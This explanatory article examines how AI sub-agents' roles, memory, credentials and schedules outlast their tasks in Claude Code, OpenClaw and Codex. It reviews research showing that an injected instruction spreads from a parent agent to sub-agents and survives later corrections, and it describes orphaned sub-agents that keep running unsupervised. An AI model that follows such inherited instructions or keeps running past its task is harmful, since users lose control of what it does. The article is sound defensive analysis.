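# Persistent sub-agents: roles, instructions and access that outlast the task

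## What a sub-agent is and what can outlast its task

A sub-agent is an AI agent that another agent, called the parent agent, creates to do part of its work. Delegation means handing over the task along with some of the authority to do it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, both routinely create sub-agents. A typical sub-agent does one job, reports back and stops. Often only the program stops, while the parent's instructions, the record of the work, the access to files and accounts, and any scheduled jobs can all remain for a later task to use.

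### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't open a file or send an email. It becomes an agent when someone puts a harness around it: the software that runs the model's tool calls, stores its records and starts or stops its tasks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the result as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened and goes round again. They don't count a system without that loop as an agent at all. (They keep a separate word, scaffold, for the parts that supply tools and memory. Harness will do for both.)

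In one turn of the loop, the model writes a request, such as to read a file of invoices. The harness checks the agent's permissions, meaning what the harness lets that agent do. If they allow the request, the harness reads the file and adds the text to the context, which is everything the model has before it while it works: instructions, conversation and earlier tool results. The harness then calls the model again with the longer context.

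The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Quine* (Ke, 2026), a design for running agents as ordinary operating-system processes, requires the program around the model to hold all the state and supply it again with every request. So a sub-agent that "remembers" something or "still has access" depends on something outside the model, such as a file, a database row, a token or a timer.

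### Why agents create sub-agents

Agents use sub-agents mainly because contexts fill up. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer building a new feature who keeps needing small facts about the existing code, such as how a service handles logins. Every file the agent reads to find these facts stays in its context, which slows its answers and raises the cost. A sub-agent can do the search in its own context and return only the answer.

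Sub-agents also save time. If separate sub-agents check a program's style, security and test coverage at once, the whole review takes only as long as the slowest check, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. Sub-agents can also specialise. One that handles database changes can carry detailed advice on undoing a failed change, which its parent doesn't need. A sub-agent's role is the standing description of what it is for and how it should behave. The role usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions that the harness gives the model at the start. A sub-agent with a narrow role can also have limited tools, so that a reviewer, for example, can read documents but not damage them.

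A drawback of sub-agents is that a new one starts with little of its parent's background and has to spend time gathering it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends staying in the main conversation for work with a lot of back and forth. Avoiding the need to gather background again is also the most common reason for keeping an existing sub-agent.

People don't choose most of these sub-agents one by one, so what the sub-agents leave behind can build up without anyone having asked for it. In Claude Code, the model decides when to create sub-agents and how many, and sub-agents can create their own, by default up to three layers deep and twenty at once. By default, OpenClaw instructs an agent in its main session to delegate anything more involved than a direct reply, according to its *Sub-agent tool reference*.

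### What a sub-agent receives

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, give an exact account of the moment of creation. In their model, a parent *a* creates a child *b* with four settings:

- a role, ρ(*b*);
- a set of capabilities, κ(*b*), such as creating sub-agents, stopping them or talking to the user;
- a memory mode, μ(*b*), which gives the child all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it or none;
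- a lifespan, λ(*b*).

Tools and outside services aren't on the list because they follow from the role. A mapping τ assigns resources to each role, and the child's access should stay within those assigned to its own role, τ(ρ(*b*)). Anyone who keeps a role for later therefore also keeps the right to use its tools and services.

In Claude Code, for example, a new sub-agent gets its own system prompt, a task message written by the parent, the project's standing instruction files (with a few exceptions) and the definitions of its tools. It doesn't get the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. Although this limits its information, its access is wide by default. It gets every tool open to sub-agents unless its role lists particular ones, and it takes on the main conversation's permission settings. The exception to the limit on information is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with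 a copy of the whole conversation so far. OpenClaw also lets a sub-agent start either clean or with a copy of the conversation.

### Five things that can remain

The running process, meaning the program as it executes, is the easiest to notice. It can end when the work finishes, when it crashes or when someone stops it, but it may also keep running. OpenClaw sets no time limit on a sub-agent's run unless someone configures one, and a detached sub-agent runs separately from its parent. A sub-agent still running after its parent has stopped is called an orphaned sub-agent, and it may have nobody in charge of it.

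The saved role is only text, often a small file on disk in Claude Code. The model uses the short description attached to each role to decide where to send a task, so an old role can get new work without anyone asking for it by name.

Context and memory persist in different ways. When a run ends, the harness has usually saved the context to a transcript, and a resumed Claude Code sub-agent gets back every earlier tool call, result and piece of reasoning. Memory consists of notes or records that stay outside the context until the harness or the agent loads them. A new sub-agent can read them, so it may start with an old sub-agent's conclusions but none of the evidence for them.

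A permission is a setting inside the harness, while a credential is a key or token that proves to an outside service that an agent may use it. The service cannot detect that a sub-agent has finished, so the credential keeps working until it expires, if it ever does, unless someone revokes it (withdraws it early). When a sub-agent finishes, the Claude Code harness disconnects the tool servers that the sub-agent's own definition set up, but closing a connection does not cancel the key that opened it. Connections that the sub-agent shared with the parent session stay open for the parent.

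Scheduled or queued work is an instruction to start something later, and it needs no running process in the meantime. Cloudflare has built its agent-hosting platform around this. The company's *Long-running agents* describes an agent as an entity that exists continuously and runs intermittently. The platform puts an agent to sleep after about two idle minutes. Variables in memory and half-finished web requests are lost, while stored data and schedules survive. A sub-agent can also set its own schedules. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* explains that the platform wakes the top-level parent at the scheduled time and routes the job to the child that set it.

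Ending one of the five needn't end the others. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* has a neat line for this: "A subagent run ends; a session does not." (A session is one continuous stretch of an agent's work, which someone may close and later resume.) The details are in OpenClaw's *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions*, and Anthropic has similar rules for scheduled tasks in Claude Code. Put side by side, the products look like this:

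| Event | What ends | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A parent aborts a sub-agent (Cloudflare) | Its process and those of its own sub-agents | Its stored data; the next call restarts it |
| A parent deletes a sub-agent (Cloudflare) | Its process and its stored data | The program code that defines it; the next call makes a blank one |
| A run reaches its time limit (OpenClaw) | The run | The session, until the harness archives it, normally after an hour |
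| The harness archives a session (OpenClaw) | The session | The transcript, under a new file name |
| A sub-agent finishes (Anthropic) | Connections from its own definition | The role file, the transcript (30 days by default) and shared connections |
| A user closes a session and resumes it (Anthropic) | Background commands | Most scheduled tasks that haven't expired |

OpenClaw's "delete" clean-up option archives the session at once but keeps the transcript. Its archiving timers don't survive a restart of the central program, so a session can stay open well past its scheduled archiving time. On Cloudflare, a parent doesn't automatically list or control the longer workflows that its sub-agents have started, so it can finish without tracking them. These are the vendors' accounts of how their software should behave. When Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, they found sub-agents holding far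 more of the parent's context than their jobs required.

### Lifespan and interaction

Cai and colleagues distinguish sub-agents in two separate ways, one of which is by lifespan. A one-time sub-agent exists for a single or bounded task, while a persistent one stays active for a continuing responsibility.

The other is about interaction. Some sub-agents, which Cai and colleagues call task-oriented, start from a fixed system prompt, do a defined piece of work, return one result and keep nothing between tasks. Others, which they call session-based, hold a continuing conversation with the parent or the user and build up context from turn to turn.

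The two distinctions overlap. A sub-agent that holds a continuing conversation is persistent by definition, but one that returns a single result may or may not be persistent. For example, a nightly checker has a standing responsibility even if it starts each evening with no memory of the night before.

In a continuing conversation, a false or malicious instruction can stay in the context and affect every later turn. A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context avoids this, but every new copy will have any fault that is in its starting prompt.

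OpenClaw makes the interaction distinction a setting, either "run" (the default) or "session". It recommends creating a persistent, visible session only when the user asks for a separate one or needs to come back and steer the work, not just because a job is long.

In practice the labels describe what someone intended at the start. When a finished Claude Code sub-agent receives a message, it restarts automatically in the background with its old history, so a parent can create a sub-agent for one job and turn it into a lasting one by writing to it again. Two built-in types can't restart this way, and a sub-agent that the user stopped by hand stays stopped until the user restarts it.

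### An invented example: the October invoices

Suppose a company's finance agent creates a sub-agent in early November to check October's invoices. The finance manager has approved one supplier, Harrow Paper, until 31 December, so the parent tells the sub-agent to treat Harrow as already approved and skip the usual supplier check. It also gives the sub-agent access to the ledger, including the right to mark invoices as cleared for payment. The work goes well, and in January someone asks for the invoice checker again. By then Harrow's approval has lapsed, and a new Harrow invoice is among those to be checked.

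The process ended in November, minutes after it began. Anyone looking through a list of running agents over Christmas would have found nothing.

The role is still there because the parent saved it for next time. If the parent wrote the sentence about Harrow in the role, every new sub-agent made from that role will have it. If the parent wrote it in the task message, a sub-agent will have it only when someone resumes the old one with its history.

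On Claude Code's default settings, the harness would have deleted that history with the transcript in December. But suppose the sub-agent could keep notes and wrote "Harrow Paper: approved, no check needed". Because the note has no date or approver's name on it, by January it reads like a plain fact about the supplier.

Access to the ledger requires a permission and a credential. The permission is restored when the role is, because the role lists the ledger among its tools. The credential is a token that the accounting system issued for a year, and it still works.

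A schedule can also outlast the task. Two of October's invoices were in dispute, so the sub-agent scheduled itself to check them, and anything new, on the second of each month. In Claude Code's session scheduler, a recurring task expires after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. But if the job were a cloud task, which Anthropic runs on its own machines even with no session open and the user's computer off, it could still be running in January. That month's check might then start before anyone asked for it.

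The bad outcome is that the January sub-agent clears the Harrow invoice without a supplier check. This can happen only if both the old sentence and the ledger access are left over. With just the sentence, the sub-agent could only make a wrong recommendation, which a person might catch. It would send Harrow through the normal check if it had just the access.

Telling the parent might not help if, for example, the finance manager does so on 2 January, when the scheduled check is already under way. Cai and colleagues describe the general problem. A child *b* created at time *t*₀ holds a snapshot of its parent *a*'s memory from that moment, *m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*) at *t*₀, and the child's copy doesn't change when the parent's memory later does. They add that passing on less at the start doesn't solve this, since even a small copy can go out of date. The invoice checker was given only one sentence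 about Harrow, and it still went out of date.

Deleting everything in November would have prevented the mistake, but a new sub-agent would then have had to work out again how the ledger is laid out and which suppliers number their invoices oddly. The company could have kept the old sub-agent's notes on these things and let the ledger token expire at the end of the job. It could also have had the parent write "approved until 31 December" instead of "approved", which might have been enough by itself, provided the harness gives the model the current date.

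## Claude Code: roles saved as files and sub-agents with their own memory

The invoice checker's role survived because its parent saved it. In Claude Code, a saved role is a short text file. Settings such as the sub-agent's name and tools go at the top, and everything below them becomes the system prompt. Only the name and a description of when to use the sub-agent are required.

Users can write the file by hand, but Anthropic suggests asking Claude to do it. In its tutorial, the user asks for a personal "code improver" that points out problems in a program and suggests better versions without changing anything. Claude writes the file, and the user then opens it to check that the settings match the request. The system prompt is two sentences long. The role is then available in every project on that computer. Claude Code normally detects edits to the file within seconds and uses the new version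 the next time it delegates a task.

Mistakes in the file are easy to miss because Claude Code ignores any setting whose name it doesn't recognise and reports no error in the session. For example, if someone types "tool" instead of "tools" above a short list of permitted tools, Claude Code ignores the list and the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents.

### Five places to keep a role

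The location of the file decides who can use the role and for how long. If two roles have the same name, Claude Code uses the one from the location with the higher priority. The order comes from Anthropic:

| Priority | Location | Who can use the role | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation's managed settings | Everyone the settings cover | An administrator removes it |
| 2 | The command that starts Claude Code (`--agents`) | The user, in that session | The session ends |
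| 3 | The project's folder (`.claude/agents/`) | Anyone working on the project | Someone deletes the file |
| 4 | The user's home folder (`~/.claude/agents/`) | The user, in all projects | The user deletes the file |
| 5 | A plugin, meaning an installed add-on | Anyone who has the plugin enabled | The user disables the plugin |

Only a role made for a single session disappears by itself, because Claude Code never saves it to disk. Anthropic recommends this kind for quick tests and scripts. It advises teams to put project roles under version control, the system that records and shares changes to a project's files, so that colleagues receive the roles along with the code and can improve them.

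Deleting a role's file doesn't always remove the role. If a project and a user both have a role called "code-reviewer", Claude will use the user's version once the project's file is deleted. Blocking the name in the permission settings is safer because it stops Claude from using either version.

Claude Code doesn't automatically remove old roles. It shows a warning when the roles' descriptions total more than 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but it still loads them all.

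### Settings that limit what a sub-agent can do

A tool list can name either the tools a sub-agent may use or the ones it may not. Even a short list of permitted tools may allow more than it seems to. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic still described a sub-agent with two search tools, a file reader and Bash, which runs typed commands, as unable to edit or write files. By 29 November, Anthropic had corrected this because Bash commands can change files.

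The permission mode determines when a sub-agent has to stop and ask the user. In plan mode, for example, it can only read and explore. A role can set its own mode, but the main conversation's mode often overrides it. If the main conversation is in auto mode, where an automatic classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code ignores the role's mode. According to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On those plans, a stricter mode saved in a role therefore has no effect unless the user also changes the session's mode.

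A permission can also outlast the sub-agent that asked for it. If a background sub-agent asks to run a command and the user allows it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that permission to the whole session, including the main conversation. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), since 15 July "always allow" answers apply to the whole project folder and carry over to later sessions. One sub-agent's request could therefore leave a permission that every later agent on the project can use.

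The maximum-turns setting limits how many times a sub-agent can repeat its loop. When a sub-agent reaches the limit, Claude Code returns its work so far, marked as partial, and the parent can resume the sub-agent. The setting is useful when a sub-agent gets stuck, but it only limits a single run.

Since 1 July 2026, sub-agents have run in the background by default, so the parent and the user can keep working. The role's background setting keeps a sub-agent in the background even when the parent asks to wait for it. A background sub-agent can leave a command running after its turn ends, so it may look finished while work is still going on. Claude Code notifies the sub-agent when the command finishes.

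### What loads at the start, and the memory setting

A new sub-agent gets its role, its task message, the project's instruction files and a summary of the project's current state from version control. It also gets any skills its role lists, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of jobs. Sometimes it gets a list of the other named agents in the session, but Claude Code doesn't update that list for agents named later.

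Anthropic has fixed a similar problem with the version-control summary. In July 2026, Anthropic said the summary dated from the start of the parent's session, so a sub-agent created hours later could begin with outdated information. Claude Code now makes the summary when the sub-agent starts.

A new sub-agent doesn't get the main conversation's saved notes, but a setting in its role can give it its own memory folder, which remains after the session. *Agent memory*, a third-party guide, dates this setting to February 2026 and notes that every run started from scratch until then. Each time the sub-agent starts, Claude Code copies the beginning of the folder's main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the system prompt. It also adds instructions to read the folder and keep it up to date.

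The sub-agent's notes end up in its system prompt, next to its maker's instructions, so a role with memory can change over time even if nobody edits the role file.

The memory setting has three scopes:

- User scope puts the notes in the user's home folder, where the sub-agent can use them in every project.
- Project scope puts them in the project's folder, and colleagues can receive them through version control.
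- Local scope also puts them in the project's folder, but leaves them out of version control.

Anthropic now recommends project scope, but the sample reviewer in the same documentation was set to user scope, so anyone who copies it gets the widest scope. *Agent memory* also listed user scope as the recommended default.

Turning on memory also gives the sub-agent tools to read, write and edit files, even if the role's tool list omits them. Anthropic says the sub-agent needs these tools to manage its notes, but does not mention restricting them to the memory folder. Someone who adds memory to a read-only reviewer may not realise that it can now change files.

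Anthropic gives no expiry date for memory folders. Since July 2026 Claude Code has recorded when each memory file last changed. With that record, the January sub-agent could have seen that the note about Harrow Paper was two months old, but not that the approval had ended on 31 December.

### Going back to a finished sub-agent

The parent agent normally receives a sub-agent's ID when the sub-agent finishes, and can resume it by sending a message to that ID. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has also listed the session's finished sub-agents for the user, who can reopen one from the list and message it, even after restarting Claude Code.

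Resuming sub-agents can also take a session over Claude Code's limit of twenty running at once, because Claude Code checks the limit when it creates a sub-agent but not when it resumes one.

Claude Code stores each sub-agent's transcript separately from the main conversation. When the main conversation grows too long, the harness replaces its older parts with a summary but does not change the sub-agents' transcripts. A finished sub-agent's transcript may therefore contain details that its parent has lost, which is a good reason to resume that sub-agent.

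The 30-day limit on transcripts is a default that users can change. The role file and the memory folder have no such limit.

### Sub-agents of sub-agents

Anthropic has changed its limit on sub-agent nesting several times. In June 2026 it began to let sub-agents create their own sub-agents, up to five levels below the main conversation. Users couldn't change this cap, which Anthropic (2026) said was meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". Anthropic turned nesting off by default on 21 July, then turned it back on on 24 July with a default limit of three levels. The default was still three at the end of November, but users can now set their own limit.

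The harness doesn't give sub-agents at the lowest level the tool for creating more sub-agents, so they have to do their work themselves. This limits how deeply sub-agents can be nested, but not their total number. Anthropic added a default limit of 200 sub-agents per session on 17 July, but its current documentation lists no limit on the total.

Nesting can also leave a sub-agent running after the one that created it has finished. When a person is working in a terminal, a sub-agent waits for the sub-agents it has created before it finishes. In a script, or in a program built with Anthropic's development kit, it doesn't wait for those running in the background. A background sub-agent that outlasts its parent reports to the main conversation.

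### An invented example: one reviewer, two projects

Suppose a programmer works on a company's internal reporting tool. Staff reach the tool through a gateway that checks their login, so the tool's own code doesn't check it again. In October the programmer creates a role called "code-reviewer", saves it in the project's folder and, following Anthropic's sample, chooses user-scope memory. The reviewer keeps reporting missing login checks. The programmer explains the gateway, and the reviewer saves a note: "Don't report missing login checks. The gateway handles them."

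In December the programmer starts work on a public web shop, which has no gateway, and copies over the reviewer's file from the old project, where it worked well. The file doesn't mention gateways or logins. But Claude Code names each memory folder after the role, and both roles are called "code-reviewer", so the new reviewer starts with the old notes in its system prompt. When a colleague adds a page that shows a customer's orders without checking who is logged in, the reviewer approves it.

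The cause would be hard to find, because the role file looks harmless and Claude Code has already deleted the October transcript in which the programmer explained about the gateway.

Putting the project's name on the note might have helped, but a date wouldn't have, because the note is still true of the reporting tool. A good model could also find that the shop has no gateway and ignore the note, so the mistake isn't certain.

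Either project or local scope would have prevented it by keeping the notes in the reporting tool's folder. With project scope, colleagues could also have read the note and corrected it. Giving the second role a new name would have worked too, because that role would have started with an empty folder.

The programmer could also have left memory off and written the fact about the gateway in the reporting tool's instruction file. Claude Code would then have given it to every new reviewer on that project, but not to reviewers on the shop. I think this is best for a fact the whole team relies on, because a person has to write it down deliberately.

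Saving the role in the project's folder didn't help, because the role's location and its memory scope are separate settings. Even a role made for a single session can have user-scope memory, so its notes would remain after the session ended and the role disappeared. A read-only tool list wouldn't have helped either, since the memory setting turns writing back on.

### Why Anthropic recommends keeping roles and memory

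The main reason to save a role is convenience. Anthropic advises users to do so "when you keep spawning the same kind of worker with the same instructions". Users write the instructions once, use them in any project and share them with colleagues. Another reason is specialisation, and a role with simple work can run on a cheaper model. Memory also saves users from repeating themselves. Anthropic mentions preferences, corrections and project decisions as things a sub-agent can remember.

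Anthropic also recommends saved roles as a way to enforce limits, which may be the better argument for them. A parent agent writes a new task message each time it delegates, and often nobody reads it. A role file stays the same until someone changes it, so a person can check it once, and its tool list applies every time. If no suitable role exists, Claude may use its general-purpose sub-agent, which can use every tool available to sub-agents. Deleting all saved roles could therefore give a project's sub-agents more access than before.

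This argument is weaker for memory, because the sub-agent can change its notes without review. Project scope helps if the team reviews changes to the notes as it does code changes.

Anthropic's documentation has no figures for how much time roles and memory save, or for how often old notes mislead a sub-agent. It does describe how to test roles that come in plugins, by running the same prompts with and without the plugin and scoring the results.

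### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar system. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, current releases have sub-agents turned on by default, and users can define their own with separate instructions and models. OpenAI's *Customization* gives specialisation as the reason, as it is for Claude Code. One sub-agent might run tests while another reads the logs of a live service, each with the tools for its job. Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found the feature very similar to Claude Code's when OpenAI made it generally available on 16 March. Codex also keeps custom roles as text files in the user's home folder.

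The bigger difference is that Claude Code lets the model decide when to create a sub-agent, while Codex users generally have to ask for one. The exception is Ultra, the highest setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work product, which lets the model delegate without being asked.

Codex also had tighter defaults in the first half of 2026. In March, *Codex CLI Subagents* (Vaughan, 2026) gave the default nesting depth as one level, so sub-agents couldn't create their own sub-agents. In May, *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) described Codex as closing each sub-agent's thread when its work is complete, although in March the parent had a command for resuming an agent. With these defaults, Codex should leave fewer unrequested sub-agents behind than Claude Code does. Its saved roles, like Claude Code's, stay on disk until someone deletes them.

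## OpenClaw: parent instructions found in an unrelated sub-agent

It is harder to see what a sub-agent has picked up from its parent's conversation than to read a role file or a memory folder. Cai and colleagues at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested this on OpenClaw and published the results in May 2026. In one test, a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history followed a rule that the researchers had given its parent.

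### Full, partial or no inheritance

In their model, *m*(*a*) is everything a parent *a* can draw on, including its conversation and saved notes, and *m*(*b*) is the same for its child *b*. The child's memory mode limits what it may inherit:

| Mode | Limit | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Full | *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*) | Anything the parent has |
| Partial | *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*) | Only what the parent selects for this child |
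| None | *m*(*b*) ⊆ ∅ | Nothing |

The sign ⊆ means everything on the left is also on the right, and ∅ is the empty set. Cai and colleagues call this rule memory isolation. It must apply only to what a child inherits, because otherwise a child in the last row couldn't remember its own work.

They argue that OpenClaw breaks the rule by copying the parent's whole memory whatever the mode, so that *m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*). This matters most when the parent's memory contains something harmful, such as a malicious instruction, which they call ε. An attacker can get ε into the main agent's memory without access to the computer, by putting it in something the agent reads, such as a group chat or a web page. If every new sub-agent gets a full copy of its parent's memory, ε then passes to the main agent's new sub-agents, and from them to any they create, without the attacker doing anything more.

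How far a bad instruction in the main agent can spread depends on the number of sub-agents. By default, an OpenClaw session can have five active at once. In May 2026, sub-agents couldn't create their own unless a user changed a setting, so the instruction could reach five at a time. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* gives the present default as five layers. With five sub-agents under every agent, that allows 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents. Nobody is likely to pay for that many, but two full layers would still contain 30.

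Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. It applies to sub-agents that hold a continuing conversation. A sub-agent that does a single job from a fixed prompt gets ε only if the parent's bad text ends up in that prompt. A sub-agent can also have an instruction in its context and not follow it, so the formal argument had to be tested.

### The joke-teller test

Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw with mostly default settings but turned on its command-line tools. They set up a server on Discord, a chat service, where they and the agents could message each other.

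First they told the main agent to read a file called hello.txt in a shared folder and report its contents whenever a user's message contained the word "popcorn". They tested this rule, and it worked.

Then they had the main agent create a sub-agent called "history-jokester" to tell jokes about history. They gave it no instructions about the file or the folder. After changing the text in hello.txt, they sent the sub-agent a phrase containing "popcorn". The sub-agent read the file and reported the new text.

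Changing the file was a sensible precaution, because a sub-agent that gave the old text might only have been repeating something from a copied conversation. The new text shows that it opened the file itself. Cai and colleagues conclude that the inheritance is "unrestricted and live", but "live" is an overstatement because only the file was live. The rule could still have been copied when the sub-agent was created, as their own model assumes.

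The joke-telling sub-agent may have acted reasonably. If its context included the parent's conversation, it had a user's instruction to read the file when it heard a certain word, and then a user said that word. A person who joined a team and read its old messages might do the same. The mistake happened earlier, when the rule reached a sub-agent that didn't need it.

The joke-teller did no damage by reading out a harmless file, but the rule could have been to send the contents of a private folder to some address, and a user who asked for history jokes would have had no reason to expect that. In other tests, Cai and colleagues found too few limits on what a sub-agent could do with its tools and on its ability to stop another sub-agent.

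### What OpenClaw sub-agents are supposed to receive

The test shows that one rule passed from parent to sub-agent. It doesn't establish full copying, because Cai and colleagues don't report checking what else was in the sub-agent's context.

OpenClaw's official documentation gives a narrower account. According to an earlier edition, a sub-agent received only two workspace files, AGENTS.md (standing instructions) and TOOLS.md (notes about tools). It didn't receive the files that describe the agent's personality or its user. The current edition lists only AGENTS.md, and OpenClaw specifically excludes MEMORY.md, the parent's saved notes.

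Those lists are about files, though, and the popcorn rule was in a conversation. On conversations, the documentation distinguishes between ordinary sub-agents and those that have their own thread, a side conversation in a chat app where the user can keep writing to the sub-agent:

| Documentation | Ordinary sub-agent | Sub-agent with its own thread |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier edition | Separate session; no mention of copying | No mention of copying |
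| May 2026 | Starts clean unless the parent asks for a copy | Starts with a copy of the parent's conversation |
| Autumn 2026 | Starts clean unless the parent asks for a copy | Starts with a copy, unless someone changes the default |

The joke-teller probably had a thread. Cai and colleagues describe it as a session they could write to, and they used Discord, then the only chat service where OpenClaw supported persistent sub-agents with threads. They give the version as 3.13, presumably 2026.3.13, which came out on 14 March according to Nerdschalk's *Openclaw 2026.3.13 Brings Browser Automation Upgrades and Mobile UI Refresh* (2026). By then, new threads could already start with the parent's history. A code change from February, OpenClaw's *fix(session): prevent silent overflow on parent thread forks (#26912)*, made a thread start fresh if the parent's session was over 100,000 tokens.

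So the joke-teller may have known the popcorn rule because it had a thread, and an ordinary sub-agent might not have known it. The option to copy the conversation to an ordinary sub-agent seems to have come later. Hex, in *OpenClaw 2026.4.23*, describes it as new in that release. (Hex is an AI agent whose blog advertises a paid guide to OpenClaw, so this isn't the best source.)

If the thread is the explanation, OpenClaw didn't break the memory-isolation rule, because the joke-teller's mode was "full" and it got a full copy. The fault would then be in the default, which gave the joke-teller far more than it needed. A user who had read only the earlier edition would have had no warning of this.

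Another possibility is that the main agent saved the popcorn rule in AGENTS.md. Cai and colleagues point out that the model decides whether to leave something in the chat or write it down. Every sub-agent gets AGENTS.md, so in that case an ordinary one would have followed the rule too, even with a clean conversation. Repeating the test with an ordinary sub-agent and checking the file would be an easy way to find out which explanation is right.

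The documentation supports Cai and colleagues' account of credentials. A sub-agent can have its own credentials, but it can always fall back on the main agent's, and in May OpenClaw still didn't support fully separate credentials for each agent.

### Why copy the conversation at all?

A copy saves the parent from explaining everything again. OpenClaw recommends one when the work depends on the current conversation, earlier tool results or detailed instructions the user has already given. It advises using copies sparingly, and not as a replacement for a clear task message. Hex gives the example of a long product discussion in which the history of decisions is part of the work.

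A copy is reasonable in a thread, where the user is often continuing the same discussion. The default is the same for a sub-agent that tells history jokes, even though it has no earlier discussion to continue.

OpenClaw now puts the sub-agent's task in a separate message after the copied history, and treats any older task in that history as background. This should stop a sub-agent from taking up its parent's old tasks. It's less clear that it would stop a sub-agent from following the popcorn rule, which was a standing instruction rather than a task.

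If the parent's conversation is over about 100,000 tokens, OpenClaw starts the sub-agent without any of that conversation, even when the parent requested a copy. A difference of a few thousand tokens can therefore determine whether the sub-agent receives the whole conversation, including any safety rules from the user, or none of it. The harness reports to the parent which kind of start the sub-agent got, so the parent could repeat the rules in a follow-up message.

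Even after a clean start, a persistent, "visible" sub-agent might find its parent's conversation. OpenClaw gives these sub-agents tools for finding and contacting other sessions, which ordinary sub-agents don't get. According to OpenClaw, the tools cover every agent's sessions on the same installation by default, unless the agent using them runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment).

### Corrections that don't reach the sub-agent

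The invented invoice checker went wrong because its copy of an approval was out of date. The approval had at least been genuine. Cai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a malicious instruction. Suppose the parent has ε at time *t*₀, when it creates the child. At a later time *t*₁, somebody notices ε and removes it from the parent:

- ε ∉ *m*(*a*) at *t*₁, so the parent is clean.
- ε ∈ *m*(*b*), because the child still has its copy from *t*₀.

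(The signs ∈ and ∉ mean "is in" and "is not in".) The person who cleaned up the parent may well think the problem is over while a sub-agent still follows the bad instruction. Likewise, a new rule that a user gives the parent after *t*₀ doesn't reach the sub-agent.

A sub-agent might find the correction if the parent stores it in a file or database that both agents can read, but not if it is only in the parent's chat. Since the model chooses where to put it, the user can't be sure the sub-agent will have access to it.

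Information doesn't flow the other way either, except in the sub-agent's final answer. If a sub-agent finds out halfway through a job that a document is a forgery, neither its parent nor the other sub-agents will know until it reports.

Cai and colleagues derived the late-correction problem from their model but didn't test it. They could have done so with almost the same setup, by cancelling the popcorn rule in the main session after creating the joke-teller and then saying "popcorn" to the joke-teller.

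They instead tested a related case, using a shared file that contained the word SAFE. They asked the main agent to read the file, confirm that it contained SAFE, and then write VERIFIED_SAFE in a second file. At the same time, a sub-agent named "clown" replaced the word in the first file with COMPROMISED. At the end, the first file contained COMPROMISED and the second contained VERIFIED_SAFE. Neither agent was told what the other had done.

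An attacker could use this, because if the file were large and took a lot of work to check, other agents might rely on the old VERIFIED_SAFE for a long time. But this is an old problem in ordinary software, where one program checks something and another changes it before the first has acted on the result. It doesn't depend on inheritance, so two agents that had never been parent and child could get the same result. The test shows that agents' views of the world can come to differ, but not what a sub-agent does with an instruction that its parent has dropped.

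A correction can reach a running sub-agent if somebody sends it. In May, OpenClaw already had commands that let a user message or redirect a running sub-agent. According to OpenClaw, the harness now also shows the parent, in normal turns, which sub-agents are active and what they are doing. The parent still has to recognise that the correction applies to those sub-agents. A message only adds to the sub-agent's context, so the old instruction stays beside the new one.

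### Five more models and two more agents

To find out whether a particular model was to blame, Cai and colleagues repeated their OpenClaw tests with models from five other companies:

- MiniMax M2.5
- Meta's Llama-4-Maverick
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus
- DeepSeek-V3.2
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex

All five showed the same weaknesses. The researchers conclude that the fault is in the harness and that changing the model gives "no meaningful security improvement".

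The first half of that is convincing, at least for the joke-teller. If a harness puts a user's instruction into a sub-agent's context, most models will follow it, as they generally should with a user's instructions. The second half needs numbers that Cai and colleagues don't give, namely how many times they ran each test and how often it worked. A model that followed the inherited rule once in ten tries and one that followed it every time would both count as vulnerable, but the second would be much more useful to an attacker. Models may also differ more when the inherited rule is plainly harmful, unlike "read hello.txt".

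The models are also no longer new. OpenClaw's *Release notes v2026.9.2* show that it supported OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by that version. A newer model might be better at noticing that a rule was meant for another agent, but only if something in its context indicated this, and nothing in the popcorn rule did.

Cai and colleagues looked at two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Nous Research's Hermes. Neither lets a sub-agent hold a continuing conversation. Every sub-agent starts from a prompt written for its role, so it inherits only what the parent puts in that prompt. A malicious instruction can still reach a sub-agent if the parent includes it, but it doesn't spread automatically to every descendant.

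Late corrections are still a problem in both, however little a sub-agent inherits.

The researchers give Hermes and Agent Zero little credit for passing on less, which they say results from having fewer features. They add that nothing would enforce the limit if the developers added persistent sub-agents later. That seems fair, but users are still safer from this problem. The comparison also fits the thread explanation. As described, OpenClaw's ordinary sub-agents work much like those of Hermes and Agent Zero, so the important difference may be between two kinds of sub-agent rather than three products.

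### How long an old copy can last

OpenClaw's sub-agent runs have no default time limit, so an outdated or malicious instruction can do more harm than it could in a sub-agent that ends after a minute. OpenClaw also doesn't automatically stop a sub-agent when its parent finishes or times out, which can leave an orphaned sub-agent working from a copy of a conversation that has ended.

If a user types "/stop" in the parent's chat, OpenClaw cancels the parent's work and all the active sub-agents below it, but commands that a sub-agent deliberately started in the background can keep running.

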